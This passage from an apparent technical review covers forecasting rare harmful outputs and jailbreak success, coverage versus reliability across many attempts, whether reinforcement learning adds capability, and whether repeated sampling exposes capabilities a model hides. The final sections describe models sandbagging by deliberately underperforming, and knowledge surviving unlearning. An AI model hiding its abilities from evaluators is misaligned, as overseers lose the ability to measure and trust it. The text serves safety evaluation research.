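The Anthropic researchers tested this on machine-written queries asking for instructions about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

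| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | about 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest p among 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over all settings, the figure was 72%, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were far off. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

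In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of sampling answers. This takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The average error for the highest p was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the values of p were much larger in that experiment, which makes them easier to forecast.

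### Why this forecast can be too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the error of this forecast into parts, one of which is noise that usually pushes the forecast up. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,780. Scores therefore seem to rise faster with rarity than they do, and the extended line ends up too high. This agrees with the Anthropic results, in which about two-thirds of the forecasts were too high. A different formula for the rarities can remove the average bias but not the noise.

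Another part of the error comes from the shape of the distribution. If the highest scores curve away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low.

The most serious error occurs when the test misses a rare kind of query that appears in real use. Suppose one query in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million queries would probably include none of these, while ten billion real queries would include about a hundred. The line then reflects only ordinary queries, so the forecast can be far too low.

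*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier abstract of the same work, describes the usual upward bias as safer than a downward one. The full paper, however, warns that a bias of unpredictable size is not a reliable safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all 11 models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, a forecast based on 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for 2,050 others. They chose that example because its error was large, but it shows that a forecast can fail badly even when it covers fewer than ten times as many prompts as the test did.

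No forecasting method can make up for queries missing from the test, so Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model itself until a line fitted to a small set of queries correctly predicts the riskiest ones in a larger set. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the WildChat prompts, a version of the fine-tuning that changed the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

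Training a model on its own risk score could also teach it to fail in ways the score doesn't measure. The score in the password game covers only the first token of the reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of them, and the fine-tuned version in none.

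### Cheaper ways to measure rare outputs

All these forecasts improve if the evaluator can measure very small values of p without millions of attempts. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this problem low probability estimation. They studied small models that always picked the highest-scoring token, and estimated how often random inputs would lead to a particular rare output. Two methods beat plain random sampling. One fits a distribution to the model's token scores and extrapolates it. The other, importance sampling, worked better. It draws more of the inputs likely to produce the output, then corrects the estimate for that bias.

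Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the inputs. They make a less safe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and draw the answers from that version. Each harmful answer then counts only as much as its probability under the original model justifies:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Here h is 1 if the judge considers answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the answer's probability under the original model, and Q(x) is its probability under the less safe one. If the less safe model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a given harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success.

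This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues could estimate a p of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. If the two versions differ too much, a few answers with huge weights will dominate the estimate. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is for much smaller values of p.

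With a more efficient way to estimate p, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a request matters. The model Grok-3 rewrote 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. The rewording often changed p by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 0.15% for the riskiest rewording. The 3/n bound therefore applies only to the wording that the evaluator repeated. To draw conclusions about a request in general, an evaluator has to vary the wording during the test.

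They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest p among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the 7,725 versions at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it is much weaker evidence that the method works for new requests.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model, but they blend it with the original. At each step, they combine the two versions' token scores in a chosen proportion and draw the next token from the result. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share grows, as long as the rate is below 50%. If the blend complies 10% of the time when the original's share is 70%, and 1% of the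 time when it is 80%, extending the line gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original model alone.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to tell which of these requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts. Blending matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer attempts, and it beat importance sampling. The test measured how well the method separates requests that would succeed from those that wouldn't, which is easier than estimating p accurately. They also point out that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold for other models.

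Both methods need a less safe version of the model and access to its token probabilities. The company that trained a model has these, but outside testers of a commercial model usually don't.

### When forecasts fail

**Some requests may never succeed.** A Beta distribution gives every request a p above zero, so its forecast approaches 100% as attempts increase. A filter that blocks certain requests every time would break that assumption. Feng and colleagues suggest a variant in which a fixed share of requests never succeeds. Suppose that share is 20% in the earlier example, which had 40% success after 100 attempts and α = 0.3. Success then reaches 60% after 1,000 attempts instead of 70%, and 70% after 10,000 instead of 85%. An evaluator can't tell from 100 attempts which forecast is right, but can calculate both and report the range.

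**Requests may fall into two groups, easy and hard.** Some lists combine requests that succeed almost every time with others that almost never do, and a single Beta curve may fit neither group well. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that such a fit underestimated the success rates of three models at 100 attempts. It gave 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3%, but they had measured 67%, 22% and 15%, so they did not use it to forecast. Feng and colleagues suspect the same problem in the combinations where their own Beta fit was poor. The fit passed their statistical checks in nine of 12 cases, was borderline in one and failed in two.

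Comparing the fit with the data it came from is a quick first check, but a good match is weak evidence about larger N. Kazdan and colleagues note that even with unlimited attempts at every task, the best-fitting Beta distribution may not give the true coverage. Their data also had 10,000 attempts per problem, too few to measure any p below about one in 10,000.

**Real use may differ from the test.** The fitted α and β, and any fitted exponent, hold only for the requests, attack, model and judge in the test. The Anthropic researchers drew their test and "deployment" queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the two differ. Schwarzer and Niekum studied this in the password game. When the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and the later set contained the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83, which roughly doubles the typical error.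 They prove that, if the number of queries is large enough, two sets can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their riskiest members.

The Anthropic researchers suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This works for users whose habits change slowly, but an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal will soon send queries that no past sample contains.

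## What does a capability evaluation measure when the model gets many attempts?

Coverage measures how many tasks a model can do at least once across many attempts. This is useful when the user can check answers and try again, but it is a poor guide to reliability. With enough attempts, it also counts lucky guesses as ability. Coverage can help forecast what later models will do, because a task that a model completes once in 100,000 attempts today may be routine for a later one.

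### One success or success every time?

Giving a model N attempts at each task yields three scores: the share of attempts that succeed, the share of tasks with at least one success (coverage), and the share of tasks where every attempt succeeds. For a single task where each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the expected scores are p, 1 − (1 − p)^N and p^N. If p is 90% and N is 10, they are 90%, almost 100% and 35%.

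Someone who can run a program, see it fail and ask for another needs only one success, so coverage is the score that matters. The single-attempt score matters more to a person who asks a medical question and can't judge the answer. An agent that transfers money or deletes files can't undo its mistakes, so a company that plans to run it 1,000 times should measure how often it gets all 1,000 right.

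The same applies to dangerous capabilities. An attacker who can test a model's output in private can discard the failures. But an agent that would be caught at its first mistake has to get every step right, so high coverage on individual steps could greatly exaggerate the threat.

The single-attempt score doesn't determine the other two. The table compares three sets of tasks, the last of which has the Beta distribution from the earlier example (α = 0.3, β = 1).

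| p across tasks | One attempt | At least one of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Beta distribution | 23% | 56% | 2.9% |

At large N, coverage depends on the tasks with p near zero, and reliability depends on those with p near one. A model can therefore improve on tasks it almost never solves without changing on tasks it almost always solves, or the reverse. If p follows a Beta distribution, the all-of-N score falls in proportion to N^(−β) for large N, so α doesn't affect how fast it falls.

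An evaluator can calculate all three scores from the same batch. If C of N answers are right, the estimated chance that k attempts all succeed is

$$\frac{\binom{C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

With 190 right answers out of 200, this gives 59% for ten attempts.

Even on easy questions, current models show a large gap between their "at least once" and "every time" scores. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and solved every family at least once in four attempts. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap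 between the "at least once" and "every time" scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Repetition alone doesn't account for this gap, because a model could also fail by getting one variant wrong every time. The questions also aren't typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from one that at least one of five slightly older models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The results show that frontier models are unreliable on some easy questions, but not how common such questions are in everyday use.

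The choice of score can change which model looks best. In the security-repair test by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 had higher coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once) than GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead on the number of tasks solved in every attempt.

### When does coverage count guesses?

On a question with four answer options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. The chance that at least one of N guesses is right is 1 − 0.75^N, so a model guessing at random would get 76% coverage with five attempts and 94% with ten. Guessing does not inflate the all-of-N score in this way, because ten random guesses are all right only about once in a million times.

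Requiring open answers instead of multiple choice makes lucky guesses less likely, but a model with many attempts can still guess correctly. In the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 1,024 attempts per problem, as in some published comparisons of models, a program that picked numbers at random would answer about 64% of the problems correctly at least once.

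One remedy is to subtract what chance would achieve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use this correction for single answers to multiple-choice questions:

$$Q'=\frac{Q-Q_{\text{random}}}{1-Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Here Q is the measured score and Q_random is the score from guessing, estimated by training ten tiny models and averaging their results. For N attempts at four-option questions, the chance level becomes 1 − 0.75^N. Correcting for chance then reduces a coverage of 97% after ten attempts to 47%.

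Near the top of the scale, though, an error of one point in the measured coverage changes the corrected value by about 18 points. The correction also assumes that a model picks each option equally often when it can't solve a question, but a real model may repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

For multiple-choice questions, how often the model answers each question correctly is usually a better measure than whether it ever does. A model that only guesses gets 38 or more out of 100 attempts right less than 1% of the time, so a threshold of 38 removes nearly all the questions that guessing alone would solve. It also removes real but rare successes, which is a serious loss if the test is meant to find them.

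Rare successes are easier to interpret on tasks that can't be solved by guessing, such as writing programs that must pass many tests. For mathematics, an evaluator can read the reasoning behind a sample of the correct answers. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) recommends doing this and reporting the share of false successes alongside coverage.

### Does reinforcement learning add capability?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which AI companies use to train reasoning models, a model writes several answers to each training problem and a program checks them. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This clearly raises the single-attempt score, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets the model solve problems that the base model (the model before this training) couldn't solve at all. The disagreement depends on how one interprets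 coverage at large N.

If reinforcement learning only makes existing successes more frequent, evaluators can sample the base model many times to learn in advance what the training could make reliable. This test will miss any new abilities the training adds.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version after 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage at 256 attempts (the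 share of problems solved at least once) fell.

A simple example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a p of 5% on every problem, and training changes p to 80% on 60% of the problems and 0.01% on the rest. Training raises the single-attempt score from 5% to 48%, but after 256 attempts the base model has solved practically every problem and the trained model only 61%. The trained model can still solve the remaining problems given enough attempts, and after 10,000 its coverage would be about 85%.

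Yue and colleagues also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. On the two competition problems they examined, those answers resembled the ones the base model was most likely to write. The lower variety in the trained model's output explains only part of its lower coverage. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, the base model still had higher coverage.

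They got a different result with distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model had higher coverage than its base model at every N they tested. They concluded that distillation, unlike the reinforcement learning of the time, can teach a model new ways of reasoning.

#### Lucky answers

The first major objection was that the base models were guessing. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, a score they call CoT-Pass@K. Their base model caught up with the trained one in ordinary coverage, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model kept a higher CoT-Pass@K on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The models differed little on two easier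 sets and not at all on Minerva.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves, for AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution from the base model for five of six problems. The trained model had at least one for four of six. These samples are too small to rule out the larger effect that Wen and colleagues report.

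Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning, running it several times on each answer. If this judge sometimes accepted flawed reasoning, that would mostly raise the base model's score, since the base model produced more of it, so this error can't explain the trained model's lead. But some of the lead could come from the judge rejecting sound reasoning that the base model presented badly.

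They also offer a proof of why training improves reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Let c be the share of answers with correct reasoning, a the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and b the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average training signal for correct reasoning is proportional to

$$(1-c)(a-b)$$

This is positive whenever a is greater than b, so correct reasoning becomes more common. But the proof covers only reasoning that the model already produces some of the time, because if c is zero, training has nothing to reinforce. So the result is compatible with the view that training raises the probability of answers the base model could already sample.

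#### Problems just out of reach

In most such experiments, nobody knows exactly what the base model learned before reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. The models first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then improved single-attempt accuracy on problems of this length, but not coverage at 128 attempts. On longer problems, it raised that coverage by up to 42%, provided the problems used for reinforcement learning had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain.

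This would explain why Yue and colleagues saw no expansion on standard mathematics and programming, which had probably appeared many times in the base models' earlier training. It also fits how the method works, because if a model writes eight answers to each training problem and p is one in 100,000, it produces a success to learn from only about once in 12,500 visits. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems which most need new reasoning are the ones that provide no successes to learn from.

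Qu distinguishes two possible reasons for a low success rate. A model may lack a skill that the task needs, or it may have all the skills but rarely combine them. In experiments with three small models, reinforcement learning could fail even when a model performed every step reliably, because the model never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the skills was enough to produce some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

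The gains have limits. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write simulation programs. After training, it could solve harder variants and combine skills, both of which it had rarely managed before, but its success stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively different kind of solution.

#### Agents and the meaning of zero

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that reinforcement learning does extend what tool-using agents can do. Some of their questions require two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. More attempts won't help an agent that may search only once per attempt. With five rounds of search and 64 attempts, the agent trained with reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 such questions, compared with 77 for the base model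 and 73 for a model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems.

The difference from the base model is small. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed, and the base model solved one that the agent missed. If both were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Adding a second group of search questions, which also split five to one, lowers this to about 4%. The evidence for a difference from imitation is stronger, with a nine-to-one split on the sequential searches.

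Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. Their 64 attempts can't establish that, because a problem with no successes may still have a success rate (p) of up to about 4.6% per attempt. When they analysed how the agent improved, they also found that training shifted it towards strategies the base model already had.

Qu accepts that no finite test can distinguish a p of zero from a very small one, and instead asks whether a success is likely within a feasible number of attempts. On that definition, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing successes more frequent, but it can also make successes that were too rare to find in practice easy to find, especially when the model trains on problems at the edge of what it can do.

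Training that only raises the probability of success can still matter a great deal for safety. If the success rate per attempt rises from 0.1% to 50%, someone who can't check a thousand answers gains a usable tool. If a base model solves a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators can assume that further training could probably make it reliable at that task. They also can't rule out that further training would enable a task the model never solved in testing.

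### Can rare successes predict the next model?

The same reasoning suggests a way to forecast what larger models can do. A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish a model whose chance of success per attempt, p, is one in 100,000 from a model with no ability. With enough attempts, an evaluator can measure how p rises from one model to the next and extrapolate the trend. Seeing at least one success with 95% probability takes about 3/p attempts, or 300,000 for the model above.

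The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of each problem's pass rate and found that this average approximately followed a power law in training computation. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a model must solve every problem in the average at least once, which takes many attempts on hard problems. OpenAI also noted that larger models sometimes do worse on individual problems.

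#### Sampling until something succeeds

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea into a general method called PassUntil. The evaluator samples answers to a task until a fixed number, r, have succeeded, and estimates p as r divided by the number of attempts. Easy tasks finish quickly, so most of the sampling goes to hard ones. Sampling stops after about 100,000 attempts if fewer than r have succeeded.

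They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the pass rate p of the largest, assuming that −log(p) falls as a power of model size. One version of the forecast fitted this curve to the average over all tasks, while the other fitted each task separately and then averaged the results.

| Test | Measured | Forecast from the average | Forecast task by task |
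|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The forecasts are good, but they don't extrapolate far. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and even it solved no more than 6% of the problems on a single attempt. The experiment shows that tiny pass rates can follow a regular trend, but not that anyone can predict when a skill will become reliable.

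The estimate of p is also biased upward when r is very small, and Hu and colleagues set r as low as 1 or 2. With r = 1 and a true p of 0.1%, the estimate averages about 0.7%, because a lucky early success produces a very high value. With r = 2, the average is still nearly twice the true value. Estimating p as (r − 1) / (number of attempts − 1) removes the bias but requires at least two successes.

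On five of eight tasks that asked models to follow unusual patterns in a few examples, improvement sped up as the models grew, so the formula's forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because random guessing hides the small values of p that the method is meant to measure.

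#### Combining training and attempts

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, found that many attempts can reveal a trend that single attempts hide. They tested the Pythia models on 128 grade-school word problems at up to 10,000 attempts each, and fitted the following formula for each number of attempts k, where C is the computation used in training:

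$$-\log(\text{coverage})=E_0(k)+\frac{C_0(k)}{C^{\alpha(k)}}$$

E₀ sets a ceiling on the score that more training can't raise. For one attempt it was about 2, implying that the single-attempt score could never exceed about 14%, however large the model. Later models have solved nearly all such problems, so this ceiling was a result of fitting the curve to weak models. With about 100 attempts or more, E₀ was close to zero and the ceiling disappeared. The exponent α also rose, from 0.12 for one attempt to 0.38 for 10,000.

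Forecasts at large k, however, can't extrapolate as far in training computation. To predict the results of the model trained with the most computation, Schaeffer and colleagues needed models within a factor of about 100 of its computation for 1 or 100 attempts, and within a factor of about 30 for 10,000. The errors at 10,000 attempts were also larger.

Krajewski and colleagues combined training computation and the number of attempts in a single law, published in December 2025. They fitted it to the coverage Q of their models on HumanEval:

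$$\log(-\log Q)=\log A+\alpha\log C+\beta\log k+\delta\log C\,\log k$$

The first three terms describe a power law in training computation and another in attempts. The last term lets the two interact, which is needed because models with more training gain more from each further attempt, much as the exponent rose with model size in the Pythia family. For a given C, the exponent of k is β + δ log C.

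They fitted the law using only models trained with less than 6 × 10²¹ operations and at most 32 attempts, then tested it on the data they had held back. The average error was 2.8 percentage points, or 7.9% of the measured value. Training runs in the study used at most 6.7 times as much computation as the cut-off, so the test involved only modest extrapolation.

The law makes it possible to convert attempts into training. Setting the coverage of today's model with k attempts equal to the single-attempt score of a later model gives

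$$k=\left(\frac{C_{\text{later}}}{C_{\text{today}}}\right)^{\alpha/(\beta+\delta\log C_{\text{today}})}$$

Suppose the exponent is −0.15 for training computation and −0.3 for attempts. The power in the formula is then 0.5, so 32 attempts with today's model match one attempt with a later model trained with 1,000 times the computation. If today's model solves 5% of the tasks on one attempt, its coverage at 32 attempts is about 35%, which is also the forecast for the later model's single-attempt score. These exponents are only illustrative, and an error in their ratio has a large effect. A power of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would raise the required number of attempts from 32 to 126.

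The conversion applies to average scores, so the later model may solve different tasks from the ones today's model solves in 32 attempts. The conversion also assumes that the later model differs only in the amount of training. New tools, longer reasoning and reinforcement learning can all break the trend. For example, GPT-5's flat curve on FrontierMath did not predict GPT-6 Astra's later results. A rare success is useful evidence that a capability may be coming, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the next model won't have the capability.

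### What do official and laboratory standards require?

Official standards tell evaluators to try hard to bring out a model's capabilities but let them choose the number of attempts. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, asks signatories to minimise the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. The methods it lists include using more computation during the test, better tools and additional training. Evaluators also have to match the elicitation abilities of the people they expect to misuse the model, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming.

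AI laboratories have used a similar standard. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI aimed to approximate the full capability an adversary could extract from a model. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic told testers to consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting a realistic attacker would have. Neither document set a general number of attempts.

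Two evaluators can therefore follow the same standard and reach opposite conclusions. If a company's threshold for concern is 50% on a set of dangerous tasks, a model that scores 30% on one attempt and 60% within ten is below the threshold by the first score and above it by the second. Since the standards refer to what a misuser could achieve, the ten-attempt score is the relevant one when the misuser could recognise a success.

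The length of each attempt also matters. McFadyen and colleagues, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that newer models usually gain from larger token budgets. A test with the usual limit can therefore underestimate a new model more than an old one and make progress look slower than it is.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, show why extra attempts can't always make up for a tight token limit. They classify each attempt at a given token budget as right, wrong or unfinished. One model's answers to the same number-theory problem included a right one after 1,478 tokens, a wrong one after 3,032, and one still unfinished at the limit of 4,096. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, all three would have counted as failures.

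Jiang and colleagues model how likely an answer is to finish right or wrong at each length, then use the beta-binomial model to predict coverage for up to ten attempts. An evaluator can therefore use one set of answers to estimate scores for token limits up to the one used in the test. Predicting scores for higher limits requires new, longer runs.

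## Can repeated sampling expose a capability that a model is hiding?

Repeated sampling can expose a hidden capability only if the hiding sometimes fails. Researchers have recovered supposedly erased facts from models this way. But the number of successes doesn't show whether a model is hiding an ability or has very little of it. In a blind test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a team with 160 working hours classified only one of five models correctly. Training on a single correct solution restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything.

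### A simple model of a leak

Suppose a model can solve a task 80% of the time when it tries, but it tries in only one of every 1,000 attempts and deliberately gives a bad answer in the rest. Its per-attempt success probability, p, is then 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.08%. It has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and it is almost certain to do so in 10,000.

More generally, let c be the chance that the model succeeds when it tries, and ε the leak rate, meaning the chance that it tries. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

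$$1-(1-\varepsilon c)^N$$

The formula depends only on the product εc, so an honest but weak model that always tries and succeeds 0.08% of the time will produce the same counts as the model hiding its capability. Even a million attempts would only measure the 0.08% more precisely, without showing which kind of model it is. The difference matters a lot for safety, because anyone who gets the hiding model to try on every attempt has a tool that works 80% of the time.

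If the leak rate is zero, every attempt fails, and the 3/n bound limits p but not c. A model can also hide an ability by performing like a weaker model. Repeated sampling then gives the weaker model's success rate and doesn't reveal the hidden ability.

The wording of the task may also affect whether the model tries, so the evaluator has to vary the wording between attempts, as in tests of safeguards.

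### Facts that survive unlearning

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or dangerous facts, while leaving the rest intact. Unlearned models are a good test of the leak model, even though they aren't sandbagging strategically. This is because researchers know which facts these models once learned, and usually check whether they have forgotten them by looking at one answer per question.

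A single answer can be a badly misleading test of whether a model has forgotten information. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) showed that models seemed to have forgotten information when the software always picked the highest-scoring token, but most or all of it came back when the software sampled at random. They therefore replace the single answer with an upper bound on the chance that the next answer will leak the information. With no leaks in n answers, their bound is the exact form of the 3/n rule. With one leak in 1,000 answers, the 95% bound is about 0.47%.

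They also give a bound for partial leaks, where an answer can reveal anything from 0% to 100% of a secret. It holds for every threshold of leakage at once, but it is much looser. If none of 1,000 answers reveals more than a tenth of the secret, the bound still allows a chance of up to 3.9% that the next one will. Lowering that limit to 0.3% would take about 166,000 answers.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured how leakage grows with repetition by drawing 200 answers to each question and using the counting formula from Codex to estimate the result for up to 128 attempts. Its main test was TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, so no model could have learned the facts elsewhere. A small Llama model first learned the facts and then went through various unlearning methods, which the table lists by abbreviation. Another model judged whether each answer implied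 the correct one. Because the judgment is yes-or-no, leak@k is the same quantity as coverage here.

| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the facts, no unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Never learned the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 24.6% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
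| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 4.7% | 14.9% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. The second row weakens the support that the counts give this conclusion, because a model that never saw the facts still "leaked" 62.2% of them within 128 attempts, through lucky guesses, mistakes by the judge, or both. BLUR-NPO and LoUK ended slightly below that level, so their curves are no evidence that any knowledge survived. NPO ended 12 points above it and GradDiff 21, which is better evidence of a real leak.

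An example from a second test, based on news articles, shows how easily such guesses can happen. One question was which number would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. A model trained without the article gave the correct number, 669, in one of 64 answers.

RULE, the group's own method, repeatedly samples the model during training, collects the answers that leak and trains against them. Its score of 4.1% is about a fifteenth of that of the model that never learned the facts. This is good protection, but such a low score suggests that the model isn't merely missing the facts. The training may have taught it to avoid the right answers, or to give the kind of answers that could never match them.

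The entropy penalty in the fifth row is based on a proposal by Scholten and colleagues to reduce leaks by making the model's answers to sensitive questions less varied. It didn't help in this test. Less varied answers also make a model harder to check by sampling.

The evaluator's sampling settings also affect how much leaks. When the software sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 20% of the probability, leakage hardly rose with more attempts, even at temperature 1. When it sampled from all tokens, leakage rose steeply with more attempts, even at a low temperature. Reisizadeh and colleagues found a likely reason in the token probabilities. The first token of a forgotten fact had become unlikely, but once the software drew it, the model completed the fact with high confidence. The leak in the illustration follows a similar pattern.

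On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, NPO's score stayed at 26% however many attempts the model got, about what it would score by always choosing the same letter out of four. Given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when given no options, it wrote gibberish. The flat curve could mean that the knowledge was gone or that the model could no longer express it.

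Repeated sampling can fail to recover most of the answers that a model has apparently forgotten. In a more recent benchmark, *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied six unlearning methods to three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each question that a model had apparently forgotten, they sampled five answers and counted the fact as recovered if any of them was right. For direct questions, this recovered between 4% and 96% of the answers, depending on the model and method.

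They also tried rounding the models' weights to 4 bits of precision. Unlearning often changes the weights so little that rounding erases the difference. For one unlearning method on Qwen3-14B, sampling recovered 18% of the answers and rounding recovered 80%. For another method on Qwen3-32B, sampling recovered 91% and rounding recovered none. An evaluator who used only one of the two techniques would have judged one of these models to be much safer than it was.

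Qian and colleagues used real facts and the Harry Potter books but did not report how often a model that never learned the facts would get one right in five attempts. Some high recovery rates may also come from questions the model had barely forgotten. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one method reduced accuracy on direct questions by only 5.8%, and five samples then recovered 78% of the "forgotten" answers.

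### Models with a known hidden ability

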